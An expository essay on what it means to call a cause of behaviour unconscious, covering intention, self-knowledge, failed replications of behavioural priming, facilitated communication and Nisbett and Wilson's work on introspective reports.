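# Senses of "unconscious" and what agents and observers can know about the causes of behaviour

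## What does it mean to call the cause of an action unconscious?

In psychology and the philosophy of mind, the unconscious is the part of a person's mental life that goes on outside their awareness or control. *The Unconscious* (Kihlstrom, 2018), a survey of the field, defines it by states and processes that influence experience, thought and action "outside of phenomenal awareness and voluntary control". The idea is older than Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, though popular accounts credit him with discovering it. Most researchers now studying it work with memory tests, reaction times and patients with brain damage.

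That definition combines lack of awareness with lack of control, but one often occurs without the other. A man who blushes, for example, may know that he is blushing but be unable to help it. People also sometimes call a cause hidden in a third sense, meaning that nobody else can see it.

Here, an internal cause is any state or process inside an agent that affects what the agent does, such as a wish, a memory, a habit or a pang of hunger. Someone who calls such a cause unconscious may mean that the agent did not intend the act or did not start the process on purpose (*unintended*). They may also mean that the agent is not aware of the cause, or is aware of it but not that it had an effect (*unnoticed*), or that other people cannot detect it (*unobservable*).

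"Unintended", "unnoticed" and "unobservable" apply to different sorts of thing. "Unintended" describes an act or a process, and it leaves open who knows what about it. "Unnoticed" describes a relation between one agent and one cause, so a person can miss a headache's influence on her temper at noon and notice it at four. "Unobservable" describes a relation between a cause and outside observers, and the description is incomplete unless it specifies their equipment, since a cause that one instrument can't detect may be detectable with another.

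### Eight cases

Three yes-or-no questions have eight possible combinations of answers, each with an example. "Observable" here means that something can be detected by watching, without instruments or experiments.

| Case | The cause | Intended? | Noticed by the agent? | Observable by others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wave to a friend | The wish to greet her | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A bluff at cards | The plan to make a weak hand look strong | Yes | Yes | No |
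| The finger movements of a skilled typist | The routine that picks a finger for each key | Yes | No | Yes |
| A motive pursued without self-knowledge (disputed) | For example, a wish to outdo a brother | Yes, if there are such motives | No | No |
| A blush, felt and seen | Embarrassment | No | Yes | Yes |
| A felt but concealed craving that cuts a visit short | The craving for a cigarette | No | Yes | No |
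| A questioner's tiny head movements | The expectation of the right answer | No | No | Yes |
| A forgotten word that brings a brand to mind | The trace the word left in memory | No | No | No |

An observer cannot see a wish or an expectation directly, so every "yes" in the last column involves some inference. A cause gets a "yes" if an attentive observer could tell it from other likely causes. Anyone on the street can tell a greeting from a stretch. If a questioner moves his head very slightly only when the right answer comes up, a patient enough observer can tell that he is expecting that answer, even though he has no idea that he moves. But someone watching a card game cannot tell a bluff from a bet on a strong hand.

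In the craving case, a guest means to stay all afternoon, but he wants a cigarette and hides it. He grows restless and lets the conversation flag, and the visit is over by three. He did not intend to cut it short. He knows quite well that the craving was the cause, while his host puts it down to tiredness. (If he had left in order to smoke, leaving would have been an intended act and the case would belong with the bluff.) The typist, by contrast, means to type the sentence, and her finger movements serve that aim. But if someone stops her and asks which finger struck the last "t", she may well have to try it out to see, although the person at her shoulder saw which one it was.

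None of these senses implies another, because two examples can differ in one sense and match in the rest. The wave and the bluff differ only in what others can observe, the wave and the blush only in whether they are intended, and the wave and the typing only in what the agent notices.

The disputed case is a man's wish to outdo his brother, when he arranges his career around it, sincerely denies it, and gives his friends no way of telling. Many people doubt that anyone can aim at something without knowing it. But the three senses of "unconscious" would be independent even without this case, and a more ordinary example has the same combination of features. Someone who tries to recall a name starts the search on purpose, is not aware of how it proceeds, and shows nothing of it to anyone in the room. The dispute is about whether a *motive* can have this combination too.

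### "Has not" and "cannot"

Both of the senses that concern knowledge come in weaker and stronger forms, and it is easy to claim a stronger form than the evidence supports. A person who did not notice a cause, for example, may only have been attending to something else. Hahn and Goedderz (2020) draw a distinction of this kind in a review of their own experiments on "implicit evaluations", the quick likes and dislikes that researchers infer from indirect tests. They call a thought unconscious as a trait if the person can never introspect it, and unconscious as a state if the person happens not to be aware of it at the time. They conclude that implicit evaluations do not appear to be unconscious as a trait but may sometimes be unconscious as a state, because people seem rarely to pay attention to them.

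Kihlstrom describes a starker pair of cases from memory research. Patients with damage to the hippocampus and neighbouring structures can study a list of words and soon afterwards have no memory of doing so, yet when they complete word fragments they tend to use words from the list. Many highly hypnotisable people show a similar effect after a suggestion to forget. They cannot recall the animal names they learned under hypnosis, but they favour those names when asked to name animals. When the hypnotist gives a prearranged cue, they remember the whole list. Both the patients and the hypnotised people before the cue show an influence they cannot report, but only the hypnotised people have a memory to recover.

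Even when a person really cannot know the cause of her action, this usually means that she cannot know it without help. The amnesic patient can look at the experimenter's records and learn that she studied the word "assassin" that morning. *Unconscious Motives and Actions* (2019) sorts unconscious states by the help a person needs to reach them. She can often retrieve some at will. She can reconstruct others from clues, perhaps only under professional guidance, and there are others that only experts can reconstruct or only psychoanalysis can reach. With enough help, she may find out about a great deal that she will never notice. The patient who reads her own file knows the cause of her answer, but only from evidence that an observer could also use.

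The grades are much the same for observers: nobody saw the cause, nobody could have seen it by watching, or no measurement now available would detect it. The forgotten word is unobservable only in the middle grade. An experimenter can show the word to half of a large group and compare how often each half names the brand. This can establish that the word had an influence, although she still cannot tell whether it caused any particular person's answer. The claim that nobody can observe a cause by any means depends partly on the instruments that exist at the time.

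The evidence needed depends on which grade of "unconscious" is being claimed. A person's honest report that she didn't notice the cause of her action supports the claim that she has not noticed it. The claim that she cannot notice it requires that she still fail when an experimenter has directed her attention to the right place and given her a reason to try. It is hard to see what would establish that she cannot find out the cause by any means.

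### Where the senses came from

Leibniz argued in the early eighteenth century that stimuli we are not aware of must influence our conscious thoughts. Kihlstrom traces the idea from Leibniz through Kant and Helmholtz to Eduard von Hartmann, whose *Philosophy of the Unconscious* (1868) went through twelve editions. Hartmann described the unconscious as an intelligent force that ruled the universe. This fits none of the three senses, and the first scientific psychologists found it too speculative to use.

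By then, the unintended sense had a well-known use in biology. In *On the Origin of Species* (1859; editions compared at Darwin Online), Charles Darwin described a kind of selection "which may be called Unconscious". A man who keeps pointers gets the best dogs he can and breeds from his own best, with "no wish or expectation of permanently altering the breed". Darwin thought this would still change the breed over centuries. *Separated at Birth* (2007), a history of the concept, contrasts this with what Darwin called methodical selection, in which the breeder calculates the change he wants. The keeper of pointers knows he is choosing the better dogs but does not aim to change the breed. Since he does not expect the change either, the example also has a little of the unnoticed sense. Darwin also used the word in another sense. Rowlinson (2024), in *Darwin's Unconscious*, points out that he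 described earlier naturalists as recognising the kinship between species "unconsciously", which is a claim about what they knew without realising it.

Kihlstrom (2009), in *Unconscious Cognition*, describes two senses of "unconscious" in William James's *Principles of Psychology* (1890), both concerning what a person notices. In the first, a person feels something but does not attend to it. In the second, consciousness can be divided so that only one part is accessible at any moment, as James concluded from patients with hysteria and multiple personality. James preferred to call the other parts "subconscious" or "co-conscious". He also warned that talk of unconscious mental states could turn psychology into "a tumbling-ground for whimsies".

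Freud also used the word in two ways. In the descriptive sense, an idea is unconscious whenever the person isn't thinking of it, even if it is a street name they could recall on request. In the dynamic sense, it is unconscious only if the person has a motive not to know it. Freud called the process that keeps such an idea out of awareness "repression". Many experimental psychologists wanted to avoid the dynamic sense, and *Unconscious knowledge*, a 2011 survey, reports that they often wrote "implicit" instead of "unconscious".

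The behaviourists, who took over much of academic psychology after the First World War, objected to mental explanations in general, not only Freud's. In Kihlstrom's summary, they thought it was bad enough to explain behaviour by mental states that nobody could observe publicly, and worse to explain it by states that the person could not observe privately either. The linguist Noam Chomsky later gave psychologists a reason to accept the second kind of explanation again. He argued that speakers rely on grammatical structures which they cannot introspect and which linguists can know only by inference. A theory about a cause can be right or wrong even if nobody can observe the cause, publicly or privately.

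After laboratory work on the subject revived, Greenwald (1992), in *New Look 3*, distinguished two senses of being "unaware" of something. A stimulus may fall outside attention, as when a listener repeating what she hears in one ear does not attend to a voice in the other. Or a person may attend to an event but be unable to report validly on the event, its causes, or whether it happened. The second sense presupposes that the person can describe her own experience and that there is an independent description of it to check her report against. Researchers seldom have such a description, so most of the studies Greenwald placed in this category tested whether people had forgotten something they had certainly attended to. In the terms used above, both are ways for a cause to go unnoticed, and neither concerns intention.

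Uleman and Bargh found in 1989 that researchers were using at least five definitions of "unconscious". Psych Web's *Unconscious Thought Processes*, an online textbook page, gives an everyday example of each. People may be unaware of the activity, as when they tap a toe to music. It may take no effort, like finding common words in speech, or be unintended, like calling someone by another person's name. It may run by itself, as when a sleeper wakes a minute before the alarm. Or it may resist control, like the "um" that a speaker cannot stop saying. Two of the three senses are on this list, and nothing on it concerns observers.

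Psychologists tend to call a process "automatic" if it is unintended, unnoticed, effortless or hard to control, and these features need not occur together. In J. R. Stroop's colour-word task, for example, people name the colour of the ink in which a word is printed, and they stumble when the word "yellow" is printed in green. They read the word without intending to and cannot stop themselves, but they are well aware that it interferes.

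By 2008, different branches of psychology defined "unconscious" differently. In *The Unconscious Mind*, Bargh and Morsella (2008) complain that cognitive psychologists equate it with "subliminal", meaning the effects of stimuli too faint or brief to perceive consciously. Social psychologists, they say, have traditionally defined it by lack of intention, and they use that definition to argue that the unconscious is as flexible and complex as conscious thought. *Definitely maybe*, a 2017 commentary, supports their broader view of the subject, arguing that what minds do with stimuli they fail to perceive is only a part, possibly a small part, of what they do without awareness.

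The two definitions can lead the same laboratory to opposite answers. Tsikandilakis, Bali and colleagues (2026), in *From Subliminality, to the Unconscious Mind*, object that psychologists still often treat the subliminal and the unconscious mind as the same thing. In *Remaking “The Unconscious” Paradigm, Act I* (2026), they adjusted the display of emotional faces for each participant until that participant detected them no better than chance. The faces then had no measurable effect on sweating, heart rate, facial expression or what participants reported, and a Bayesian analysis favoured no effect over an effect too small to detect. When the faces were plainly visible, participants reported feeling a bodily response before they were aware of the emotional content, and instructions to suppress that response did not work.

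The order of events in that last result is based on the participants' own reports, which are weak support for a claim about what comes before awareness. The null result for invisible faces conflicts with Kihlstrom's judgement that "a wealth of evidence" supports subliminal perception. Some of that conflict is again about definitions, since Kihlstrom counts any stimulus too degraded for conscious perception as subliminal, while Tsikandilakis and colleagues require chance performance from every individual. A failure to find subliminal effects would not rule out the possibility that people see a thing clearly without noticing how it affects them.

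### What a person can be unaware of

A person can be unaware of the stimulus, the process that works on it, the output of that process (a feeling, a word, a judgement), or the effect of that output on what they do next.

People with blindsight are not aware of the stimulus they respond to. After damage to the visual cortex, they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet when an experimenter urges them to guess where an object there is, or how it moves, they do better than chance. In Arthur Reber's experiments on learning, which began in 1967, participants were aware of the stimulus and of their own judgement, but not of the basis for that judgement. They studied strings of letters, such as TSXS and PVV, that followed a hidden rule. Afterwards they could judge whether new strings fitted the rule, but they could not state it.

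People can also fail to notice an output, such as their jaw tightening while they are absorbed in an argument. And a teacher may know that he is in a bad mood, and even that traffic caused it, without knowing that it is lowering the marks he gives.

Hardly anyone can say how they recognise a letter or put a sentence together, and Kihlstrom counts some processes of this sort as inaccessible under any circumstances. A finding that people cannot describe *how* they reached a judgement is therefore unsurprising. A finding that they do not know *what* influenced it is much more interesting and much harder to prove.

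Researchers who study attitudes, meaning people's likes and dislikes, draw similar distinctions. Source awareness is knowing where an attitude came from, content awareness is knowing that one has it, and impact awareness is knowing how it affects one's behaviour. A manager might know that she dislikes a certain accent, but have forgotten the schoolmaster who gave her the dislike and not realise that it led her to reject an applicant. She has content awareness without the other two. Gawronski and Corneille (2024), in *Unawareness of attitudes, their environmental causes, and their behavioral effects*, examined the evidence for each kind of unawareness separately and found strong evidence "surprisingly scarce" for all three, given how often researchers claim that people are unaware in these ways.

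### Introspection, self-inference and privileged access

Someone who wonders whether she is nervous about tomorrow's interview can attend to how she feels and find that she is. This is introspection, which means judging one's own mental states by attending to them, without relying on one's behaviour. She can also notice that she has rearranged her papers four times, or reflect that most people are nervous before interviews, and conclude that she must be too. This is self-inference, which means working out one's own states or their effects from cues such as feelings, behaviour and general beliefs about people.

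Feelings can be introspected or used as evidence for an inference, and the boundary between the two is not sharp. A diner who attends to a slight queasiness is introspecting, but if he then decides that he has never really liked oysters, he is making an inference. That inference can fail in several ways. The queasiness may have come from the boat trip, he may not have noticed it, or he may have noticed it but set it aside because he thinks of himself as a man who likes oysters.

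Privileged access is a way of knowing one's own mind that other people lack even when they have the same outside evidence. Philosophers sometimes include infallibility in the definition, but it isn't required here, since a person could have private access to her own states and still be wrong about them. The condition about outside evidence matters more, because people usually know more than others about their own past just from having been there, and an observer who had followed them around would know much of it too. A test for privileged access therefore has to give the observer the same background knowledge and the same information about the situation and behaviour, then check whether the agent still does better.

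The guest who wanted a cigarette would do better than his host because he could feel the craving and the host could not. If he had only his own fidgeting to go on, he would be in the host's position. The comparison must be fair in the other direction too. A wife who predicts her husband's bad temper more accurately than he does has not shown that he lacks privileged access to his moods, because she may just have kept better track of his past moods.

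## Can a person act without intending to and still know why?

A woman carrying a full cup of tea across the kitchen sees a face at the window, jumps and spills it. She did not mean to spill the tea, but she can say at once why she did. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe discussed such a jump in *Intention* (1957) and called its cause a "mental cause", meaning one that the person knows of without having to observe herself.

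A person can, at least sometimes, act without intending to and still know why. But people also do unintended things whose causes they know nothing about. Psychologists call both kinds of action "automatic", which makes it easy to assume that people who act unintentionally don't know why they did so.

### Four features of automatic processes

In 1994 John Bargh separated four features of automatic processes (lack of awareness, lack of intention, lack of effort and lack of control) that earlier researchers had tended to treat together. He called a process without effort efficient, meaning that it runs even when the person is attending to something else. Few everyday processes have all four features.

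The interference in Stroop's colour-word task, which people notice but do not intend, is large. In 1935 his students took about 63 seconds to name the colours of a hundred plain squares and about 110 seconds to name the ink colours of a hundred words that named other colours. But the interference is partly controllable. When Amir Raz and colleagues (2002) gave highly suggestible people a hypnotic suggestion that the words would look like meaningless symbols, most of the interference went away.

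In skilled action, by contrast, a typist may be unable to say which finger struck a key, and she can also be wrong about what her fingers did. Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump (2010) had typists copy words while a computer secretly inserted mistakes into some of them and corrected some real mistakes. The typists tended to take the blame for the inserted mistakes and the credit for the computer's corrections. Their fingers, however, slowed down after real mistakes but not after inserted ones, so whatever controlled the fingers responded to a difference that the typists could not report.

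An intention can even produce the result it was meant to prevent. *Automaticity of Social Behavior* (Bargh, Chen and Burrows, 1996) describes an experiment by Daniel Wegner and his colleagues in which people completed word fragments while distracted by a second task. Those told to avoid sexist completions produced more of them than those given no such instruction. Wegner's explanation is that suppressing a thought requires watching for it, which keeps the thought easy to bring to mind. When attention runs short, the watching continues but the suppression fails. People didn't intend the sexist completions and could see what they had written, but they would have written fewer if they had not been trying to avoid them.

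### Knowing an action without observing it

Anscombe thought that intention and knowledge were more closely connected than these examples suggest. On her account, an act is intentional if the question "Why are you doing that?", understood as a request for a reason, applies to it. A person can refuse the question by saying that he wasn't aware he was doing it. For example, a man who is asked why he is sawing Smith's plank may reply that he didn't know it was Smith's. He is then sawing *a plank* intentionally, but not *Smith's plank*, and he knows that he is sawing a plank without having to watch his arm.

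Anscombe explained this kind of knowledge with a shopping list. A man goes round the shops with a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If the basket doesn't match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record, but if it doesn't match the man's list, the mistake is in what he did. Anscombe thought that an agent's knowledge of his intentional action is like the list. He knows what he is doing because he has decided to do it, whereas an observer has to look. This would be a kind of privileged access that doesn't depend on the agent having better evidence than anyone else.

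The sawing example also shows why calling an act "unintended" is incomplete without saying under which description. Donald Davidson, an American philosopher who took up many of Anscombe's problems, described a man who flips a switch, turns on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler outside. The man moves his finger once, and that single act is intentional when described as turning on the light and unintentional when described as alerting the prowler.

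An agent can also know about an effect that he does not intend. According to *Unconscious Motives and Actions*, a consequence is intentional if the agent considered it under that description, it was an aim or a means in his plan, and the action produced it in the normal way. If it was neither an aim nor a means, he brought it about only knowingly. For example, someone who drills into a party wall at eight in the morning to put up a shelf knows that she will wake the man next door. Waking him does not help her put up the shelf, and she would rather he slept through it.

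The words "in the normal way" are there because of cases like Davidson's climber, who is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight, and it occurs to him that he could loosen his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His wish caused the movement and the movement satisfied the wish, yet he did not let go intentionally. He may still know exactly what made his hand open.

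If Anscombe is right, a person who doesn't know he is doing something isn't doing it intentionally. Davidson's best-known objection is the case of a man making carbon copies. The man presses hard as he writes on the top sheet of a thick stack, because he wants ten legible copies, but he doubts that the pressure is reaching the bottom. Davidson says that if it is, the man is making ten copies intentionally, because he is trying to make them and his pressing produces them. But he does not know that he is making ten, and may not even believe it.

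One reply is that the man does not make the tenth copy intentionally, any more than the holder of a winning lottery ticket wins intentionally. This is plausible if the tenth copy is a fluke, but much less so if he is good at this and usually makes nine or ten, because the result then depends on his skill and effort in a way that a lottery draw does not.

Michael Thompson's reply is better. He points out that a man who really wants ten copies will normally lift the sheets, look, and go over the faint ones again. He is making ten copies throughout, just as someone can be baking a cake before there is any cake, and he knows he is making them. Thompson thinks that if the man has only one attempt and no chance to check, the case becomes like the lottery. But plenty of intentional acts allow only one attempt. A basketball player who sinks a difficult shot at the buzzer surely meant to, even though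 she did not know it would go in.

Others weaken the requirement. Kieran Setiya suggests that the agent need only believe to some degree that he is doing the thing, or doing it by certain means. Davidson himself accepted that an agent must know what he is doing under *some* description, and the man with the carbons knows that he is writing, pressing hard and trying to make ten copies.

Some version of this weaker principle seems right for ordinary cases. Not knowing whether one is succeeding is compatible with acting intentionally, but not knowing that one is even trying is good evidence against it. (People who believe in motives that a person hides from himself would dispute even that.)

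### Is the unconscious weaker than it looks, or stronger?

Bargh and Morsella object to equating "unconscious" with "subliminal", and argue that unconscious processes can do more than many psychologists think. A stimulus too faint or brief to perceive gives any process, conscious or not, little to work on, so the weakness of the stimulus may explain why the effects are small and simple. Most of what influences people in daily life is in plain view, so a fairer test would use stimuli of normal strength and ask whether people intend what follows. By that standard, Bargh and Morsella find several unconscious systems that guide behaviour through perception, evaluation and motivation. *Definitely maybe* compares research confined to subliminal perception with research on memory that only asks people to memorise lists.

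The argument about definitions is good, but the broader definition has its own problems. *The perspectival shift* (2014) objects that Bargh counts a process as unconscious when people cannot detect, understand or report its influence, but doesn't say whether this must be true always or only on one occasion. It also objects that the classification then depends partly on what participants believe about themselves. Someone who says that a word had no effect on her may only mean that she doesn't think that sort of thing would affect her.

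The most famous evidence for Bargh and Morsella's view of how capable unconscious processes are was the 1996 paper by Bargh, Chen and Burrows. It concerns priming, in which an incidental encounter with an idea makes that idea more active in the mind. In earlier experiments on priming and aggression, participants had already been told to give someone electric shocks, so the prime could only change how severe the shocks were. Bargh and colleagues wanted to see whether a prime could affect behaviour that nobody had asked for.

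Thirty students at New York University unscrambled sentences, supposedly as a test of language. Half of them got sentences containing words associated with old age, such as "Florida", "bingo" and "wrinkle", but none about slowness. The experimenter then thanked each student and said that the lift was down the hall. A confederate, who seemed to be waiting to see a professor, used a hidden stopwatch to time the student over 9.75 metres of corridor. Students who had seen the old-age words took 8.28 seconds on average, and the others took 7.30. When the experiment was repeated with thirty new students, the averages were 8.20 and 7.23 seconds.

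None of these students thought the words had affected them. In a check on 19 others, only one saw any connection between the words and old age, and that student couldn't say how it might change anyone's behaviour. Another group of 33 showed no sign that the words lowered their mood. In another experiment in the paper, students who had unscrambled words about rudeness were quicker to interrupt a conversation that was keeping them waiting. They waited 326 seconds on average, compared with 519 for students who had seen neutral words. However, 21 of the 34 students in the experiment never interrupted within the ten minutes allowed.

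Even if the walking result is correct, it shows less than people often think. The students walked to the lift on purpose but did not intend the pace, so the words would have changed how they did something they had chosen to do for ordinary reasons.

### The attempts to repeat it

Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, repeated the walking experiment in Brussels with 120 students, using infrared sensors instead of the stopwatch. The primed students took 6.27 seconds and the others 6.39, a difference that is not reliable and is opposite to the predicted direction.

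They then ran a second experiment with fifty students and ten experimenters. They persuaded half of the experimenters that primed people would walk more slowly, and the other half that they would walk faster. The experimenters knew which students had seen the old-age words. Infrared sensors showed that primed students walked more slowly (6.95 seconds against 6.52), but only if their experimenter expected it. When experimenters expected the opposite, the sensors recorded no difference, though the experimenters' own stopwatches showed the primed students walking faster. The primed students who slowed down tended to say afterwards that they had walked more slowly than usual. But 95 per cent of primed students in this experiment saw no link between the sentences and their walking, so at least some of them seem to have noticed that they slowed down without recognising the cause.

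Doyen and colleagues tentatively suggest that the students picked up cues from the experimenters' behaviour. Their caution is warranted, because each of the four groups had only about a dozen students. It also isn't clear that such cues explain the original result. Doyen and colleagues say that the 1996 paper reports no precautions to keep the experimenter from knowing who was primed, but the paper does report that he put the tests in packets beforehand and picked the packets at random. He could still have caught sight of a test sheet, which Doyen and colleagues found very easy to do.

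Bargh responded with an angry blog post, since deleted, in which he blamed differences in procedure. He argued, for instance, that the Brussels test contained so many old-age words that the students might have noticed them, which would cancel the effect. But National Geographic's *A failed replication draws a scathing personal attack from a psychology professor* points out that Bargh's own methods paper had said more primes would make people more likely to behave as expected.

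There had been disappointing results before the Brussels one. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), a blog post by a critic of this research, reviews the earlier studies using d, the difference between two groups divided by the typical spread within them. The two walking experiments of 1996 had d = 1.04 and 0.79, both very large effects. Two Dutch experiments published in 1998 made the same comparison and found 0.25 and 0.29, neither statistically significant. The researchers, who were mainly interested in something else, attributed the weak result to a task they had added between the words and the walk. A 2011 study did find a strong effect, at 0.70.

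Replication Index combines fifteen tests from this literature and estimates d = 0.42 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish successes. The 95 per cent interval runs from just below zero to 0.71. If the true effect were 0.42, two experiments as small as Bargh's would both succeed only about 4 per cent of the time. Such corrections are unreliable with so few studies, so the estimate doesn't rule out an effect, but it does show that the published evidence had never established whether the effect existed or how large it was.

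Larger reviews cover priming with many kinds of words and behaviour, and they disagree sharply. *On Priming Action* (Weingarten, Chen and colleagues) combined 133 studies and found a small average effect, between 0.33 and 0.35, with little sign of publication bias. *Priming Behavior* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extended this to 351 studies and concluded that the effect is real. But Replication Index notes that the preregistered studies in that collection, whose researchers committed to a plan in advance, had an average effect of 0.02.

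Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, looked only at close replications, which follow the original method as exactly as possible, and found seventy of them.

| Who ran the replication | Replications | Significant in the original direction | Average effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams with at least one original author | 18 | 12 | 0.40 |
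| Independent teams | 52 | 0 | 0.002 |

Defenders of priming can say that the effects depend on context and that the original researchers know how to produce the right context. Critics suspect that researchers with a stake in a result find ways to reproduce it, perhaps without realising it. We can't tell from the table which explanation is right. But the first one doesn't help Bargh and Morsella much, because they need priming to be a normal part of everyday behaviour. If 52 careful attempts to recreate the right conditions all failed, it is hard to believe that those conditions arise by accident in corridors and shops.

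None of this casts doubt on semantic priming, in which people recognise the word "doctor" faster after seeing "nurse". The doubt is about whether an active idea changes what people do, and the walking study and others like it are not currently a sound basis for a theory of unconscious action.

### The facilitator's hand

There is better evidence that people can produce meaningful behaviour without intending it or knowing that they are its source. In the simplest example, which Bargh and colleagues describe, a person told to hold a pendulum completely still above a table will often find it swinging, usually along the line she is trying to avoid. Ansfield and Wegner showed in experiments that trying to prevent the movement produces it. This fits William James's general principle that thinking of a movement tends to start it.

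The same thing seems to happen with whole sentences in facilitated communication. A facilitator supports the hand or arm of someone who speaks little or not at all while that person points to letters or types. Rosemary Crossley developed the method in Melbourne in the 1970s, and Douglas Biklen of Syracuse University made it popular in the United States from about 1990. People with severe autism, whom their doctors and families had thought incapable of language, seemed to be writing fluent and sometimes moving sentences. Some of the messages accused parents of sexual abuse.

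Observers could not tell who was writing just by watching, because both people contributed to every movement. Giving the two people different information solved this problem. Wheeler and colleagues (1993) tested twelve autistic people with nine facilitators at a centre in New York State. Both people in each pair looked at a picture of an ordinary object, but neither could see the other's picture. They then typed what the picture showed. The two pictures were sometimes the same and sometimes different. No one typed the name of a picture that the facilitator had not seen. When the pictures differed, any correct names typed were those of the facilitator's picture.

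Supporters of the method replied that tests make vulnerable people anxious, or that autistic people may have trouble finding particular words on demand. Either could explain a blank or a wrong answer, but anxiety can't explain why an autistic person would type the name of an object that only the facilitator had seen. Later controlled tests had similar results, and the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association now advises its members not to use the method.

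Some facilitators may have been lying, but lying is a hard way to explain the behaviour of Janyce Boynton, a facilitator in Maine. She had helped a teenage girl to type accusations against her family. When Howard Shane, a communication specialist, tested the pair by showing them different pictures, the typed answers matched what Boynton had seen. She was shocked, gave up the method and later campaigned against it. Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow (2003) found something similar in volunteers who had no stake in the method. Each volunteer rested her fingers on another person's and tried to sense that person's answers to easy yes-or-no questions. The other person was working for the experimenters and could not hear the questions, but the answers were mostly right, and the volunteers attributed them partly to the other person.

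The man with the carbon copies knows what he is trying to write and is unsure only whether it is reaching the last sheet. The facilitator, by contrast, does not know that she is choosing the letters. She rightly thinks that she is steadying someone's arm, and she does that intentionally. But if she were asked why she had written a particular sentence, she would reject the question in the way Anscombe describes, by saying that she hadn't written it.

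This supports Bargh and Morsella's argument about definitions much better than slow walking does. The keyboard was in plain view and the messages could run to paragraphs, so a search for subliminal stimuli would have missed the case. It is less clear that the facilitator composed the sentences unconsciously. She heard the question and may well have consciously guessed what the other person wanted to say. In that case she was aware of the thought but not of its effect on her hand. The picture tests can't distinguish this from a case in which she was unaware of both.

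### Knowing without having meant to

An agent who did not intend an act cannot know it by having decided on it, as the man with the shopping list knows his purchases. Lack of intention rules out only this kind of knowledge. The woman with the drill knew beforehand that she would wake her neighbour, and the climber may know from his own terror why his hand opened. Boynton had no foresight or feeling to inform her, and learned what she had been doing from a test that any observer could have read equally well.

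The confidence of the woman who spilt her tea does not by itself show that she can tell what made her jump, although she seems to be in the strongest position of all because she didn't have to consult anyone. Suppose a door slammed just as she saw the face. She would probably still say, just as quickly, that the face made her jump. But her jump followed both events, and a bystander would have seen the same sequence. If she knows which of them startled her, she must have some way of telling that the bystander lacks.

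## When people say why they acted, do they observe the cause or infer it?

The woman who spilt her tea may have felt the face at the window startle her, which nobody else in the kitchen could feel. Or she may have inferred the cause as a bystander would, from the fact that a face at a window tends to make people jump, but too quickly to notice that she was reasoning.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people usually infer why they made a judgement or a choice. On their account, a person judges which of the things around her would plausibly have led to such a response and names that, without consulting a memory of what went on in her mind. If the plausible cause was also the real one, her answer is true, but only because her theory happened to fit the case. Their claim covers judging, choosing and solving problems, which include most of what people ask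 one another to explain, but it does not cover a simple action such as a jump.

### Knowing the answer but not how it came

When people are asked for their mother's maiden name, it comes to them at once, but they usually can't say how they found it. The name is a product of their thinking, and the search that found it is the process. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people have direct access to many products. People know what they are attending to, what they feel and what they plan to do, and they know far more about their own past than a stranger does. But Nisbett and Wilson think people lack access to the process that leads from a stimulus to their response.

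An acquaintance of Nisbett and Wilson thought he could explain how he had recalled his mother's maiden name. He said he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same as his mother's maiden name. Nisbett and Wilson reply that the uncle's surname was only an intermediate product, and that he still couldn't say how that name had come to him.

This reply makes it true by definition that people can't observe their mental processes, because any step they can report counts as a product rather than a process. Nisbett and Wilson also claim that people often cannot tell what influenced them, even when they remember both the influence and the response, and experiments can test this claim.

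Nisbett and Wilson say that people get their theories about causes from several places. A driver who says he stopped because the light was changing is citing an explicit rule. A golfer may have noticed from experience that he is grumpy after a bad round. When people have no rule or experience to go on, they pick a cause that seems to resemble the effect. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may only have asked himself why people in general enjoy parties. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that he then checks his private information just once, to make sure that nobody he strongly dislikes was there.

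If they are right, people should be accurate when the real cause is easy to notice, seems likely, and has few likely alternatives. Someone who has just been punched by a stranger will correctly say why he dislikes the stranger. But people should do badly when the real cause seems too trivial to matter, such as the order in which they looked at some goods.

### Stockings, cords and bystanders

In a study by Nisbett and Wilson, interviewers posing as market researchers asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have had an effect, nearly everyone said no. Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident, while trying unsuccessfully to influence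 people with the smell of the stockings.

They admit that some shoppers may have denied the effect to avoid looking silly. Their own guess about its cause raises another difficulty. They suggest that people followed the shopper's habit of looking at everything before choosing, which would favour whatever they saw last. The last pair may then really have seemed finer to the shopper by the time she reached it. If she said she chose it for its fine weave, she would be telling the truth about what moved her, but she would not know why the weave had seemed finer when it was not.

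*Telling Just What We Know* (*Philosophy*, 2025) objects that the stocking study didn't test introspection. It argues that people introspect the process of deciding, whereas researchers have expected them to introspect the psychological causes of that process. It adds that researchers have also confused introspection with reasoning and with looking back. The objection seems right about what the shopper could have observed, since nothing in the experience of comparing stockings would have felt like the influence of position. However, it defends introspection by narrowing what it can reveal. People who ask "Why did you choose that one?" often want to know what made the difference, and on this view the person answering can't learn that by introspection.

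Nisbett and Wilson also rely on a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. The room was full of poles, clamps, pliers and extension cords, and people quickly found some easy solutions. After each one, Maier told them to find another. Most could not find the hardest solution, which was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When someone had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set a cord in motion. The person typically made a pendulum within 45 seconds.

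Most of them said that the idea had just dawned on them, or something similar. A psychology professor described imagining monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third said that Maier's hint had helped. Before giving the useful hint, Maier showed some people another that he knew to be useless, twirling a weight on a cord. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the useful one had played any part.

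Nisbett and Wilson infer from this that even those who named the right hint may have been guessing. The decoy result shows that people can feel sure a hint helped them when it did not. But it doesn't show that people who named the right hint without a decoy were guessing. They might have had better grounds for their answer.

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, the psychologists Ericsson and Simon (1980) offer another explanation of such mistakes. They argue that people can report what they are attending to, and can often recall it shortly afterwards. If an experimenter asks about something they never attended to, they have no memory of it and must infer an answer. Someone looking at the cords while thinking about poles might see a cord swing without attending to it.

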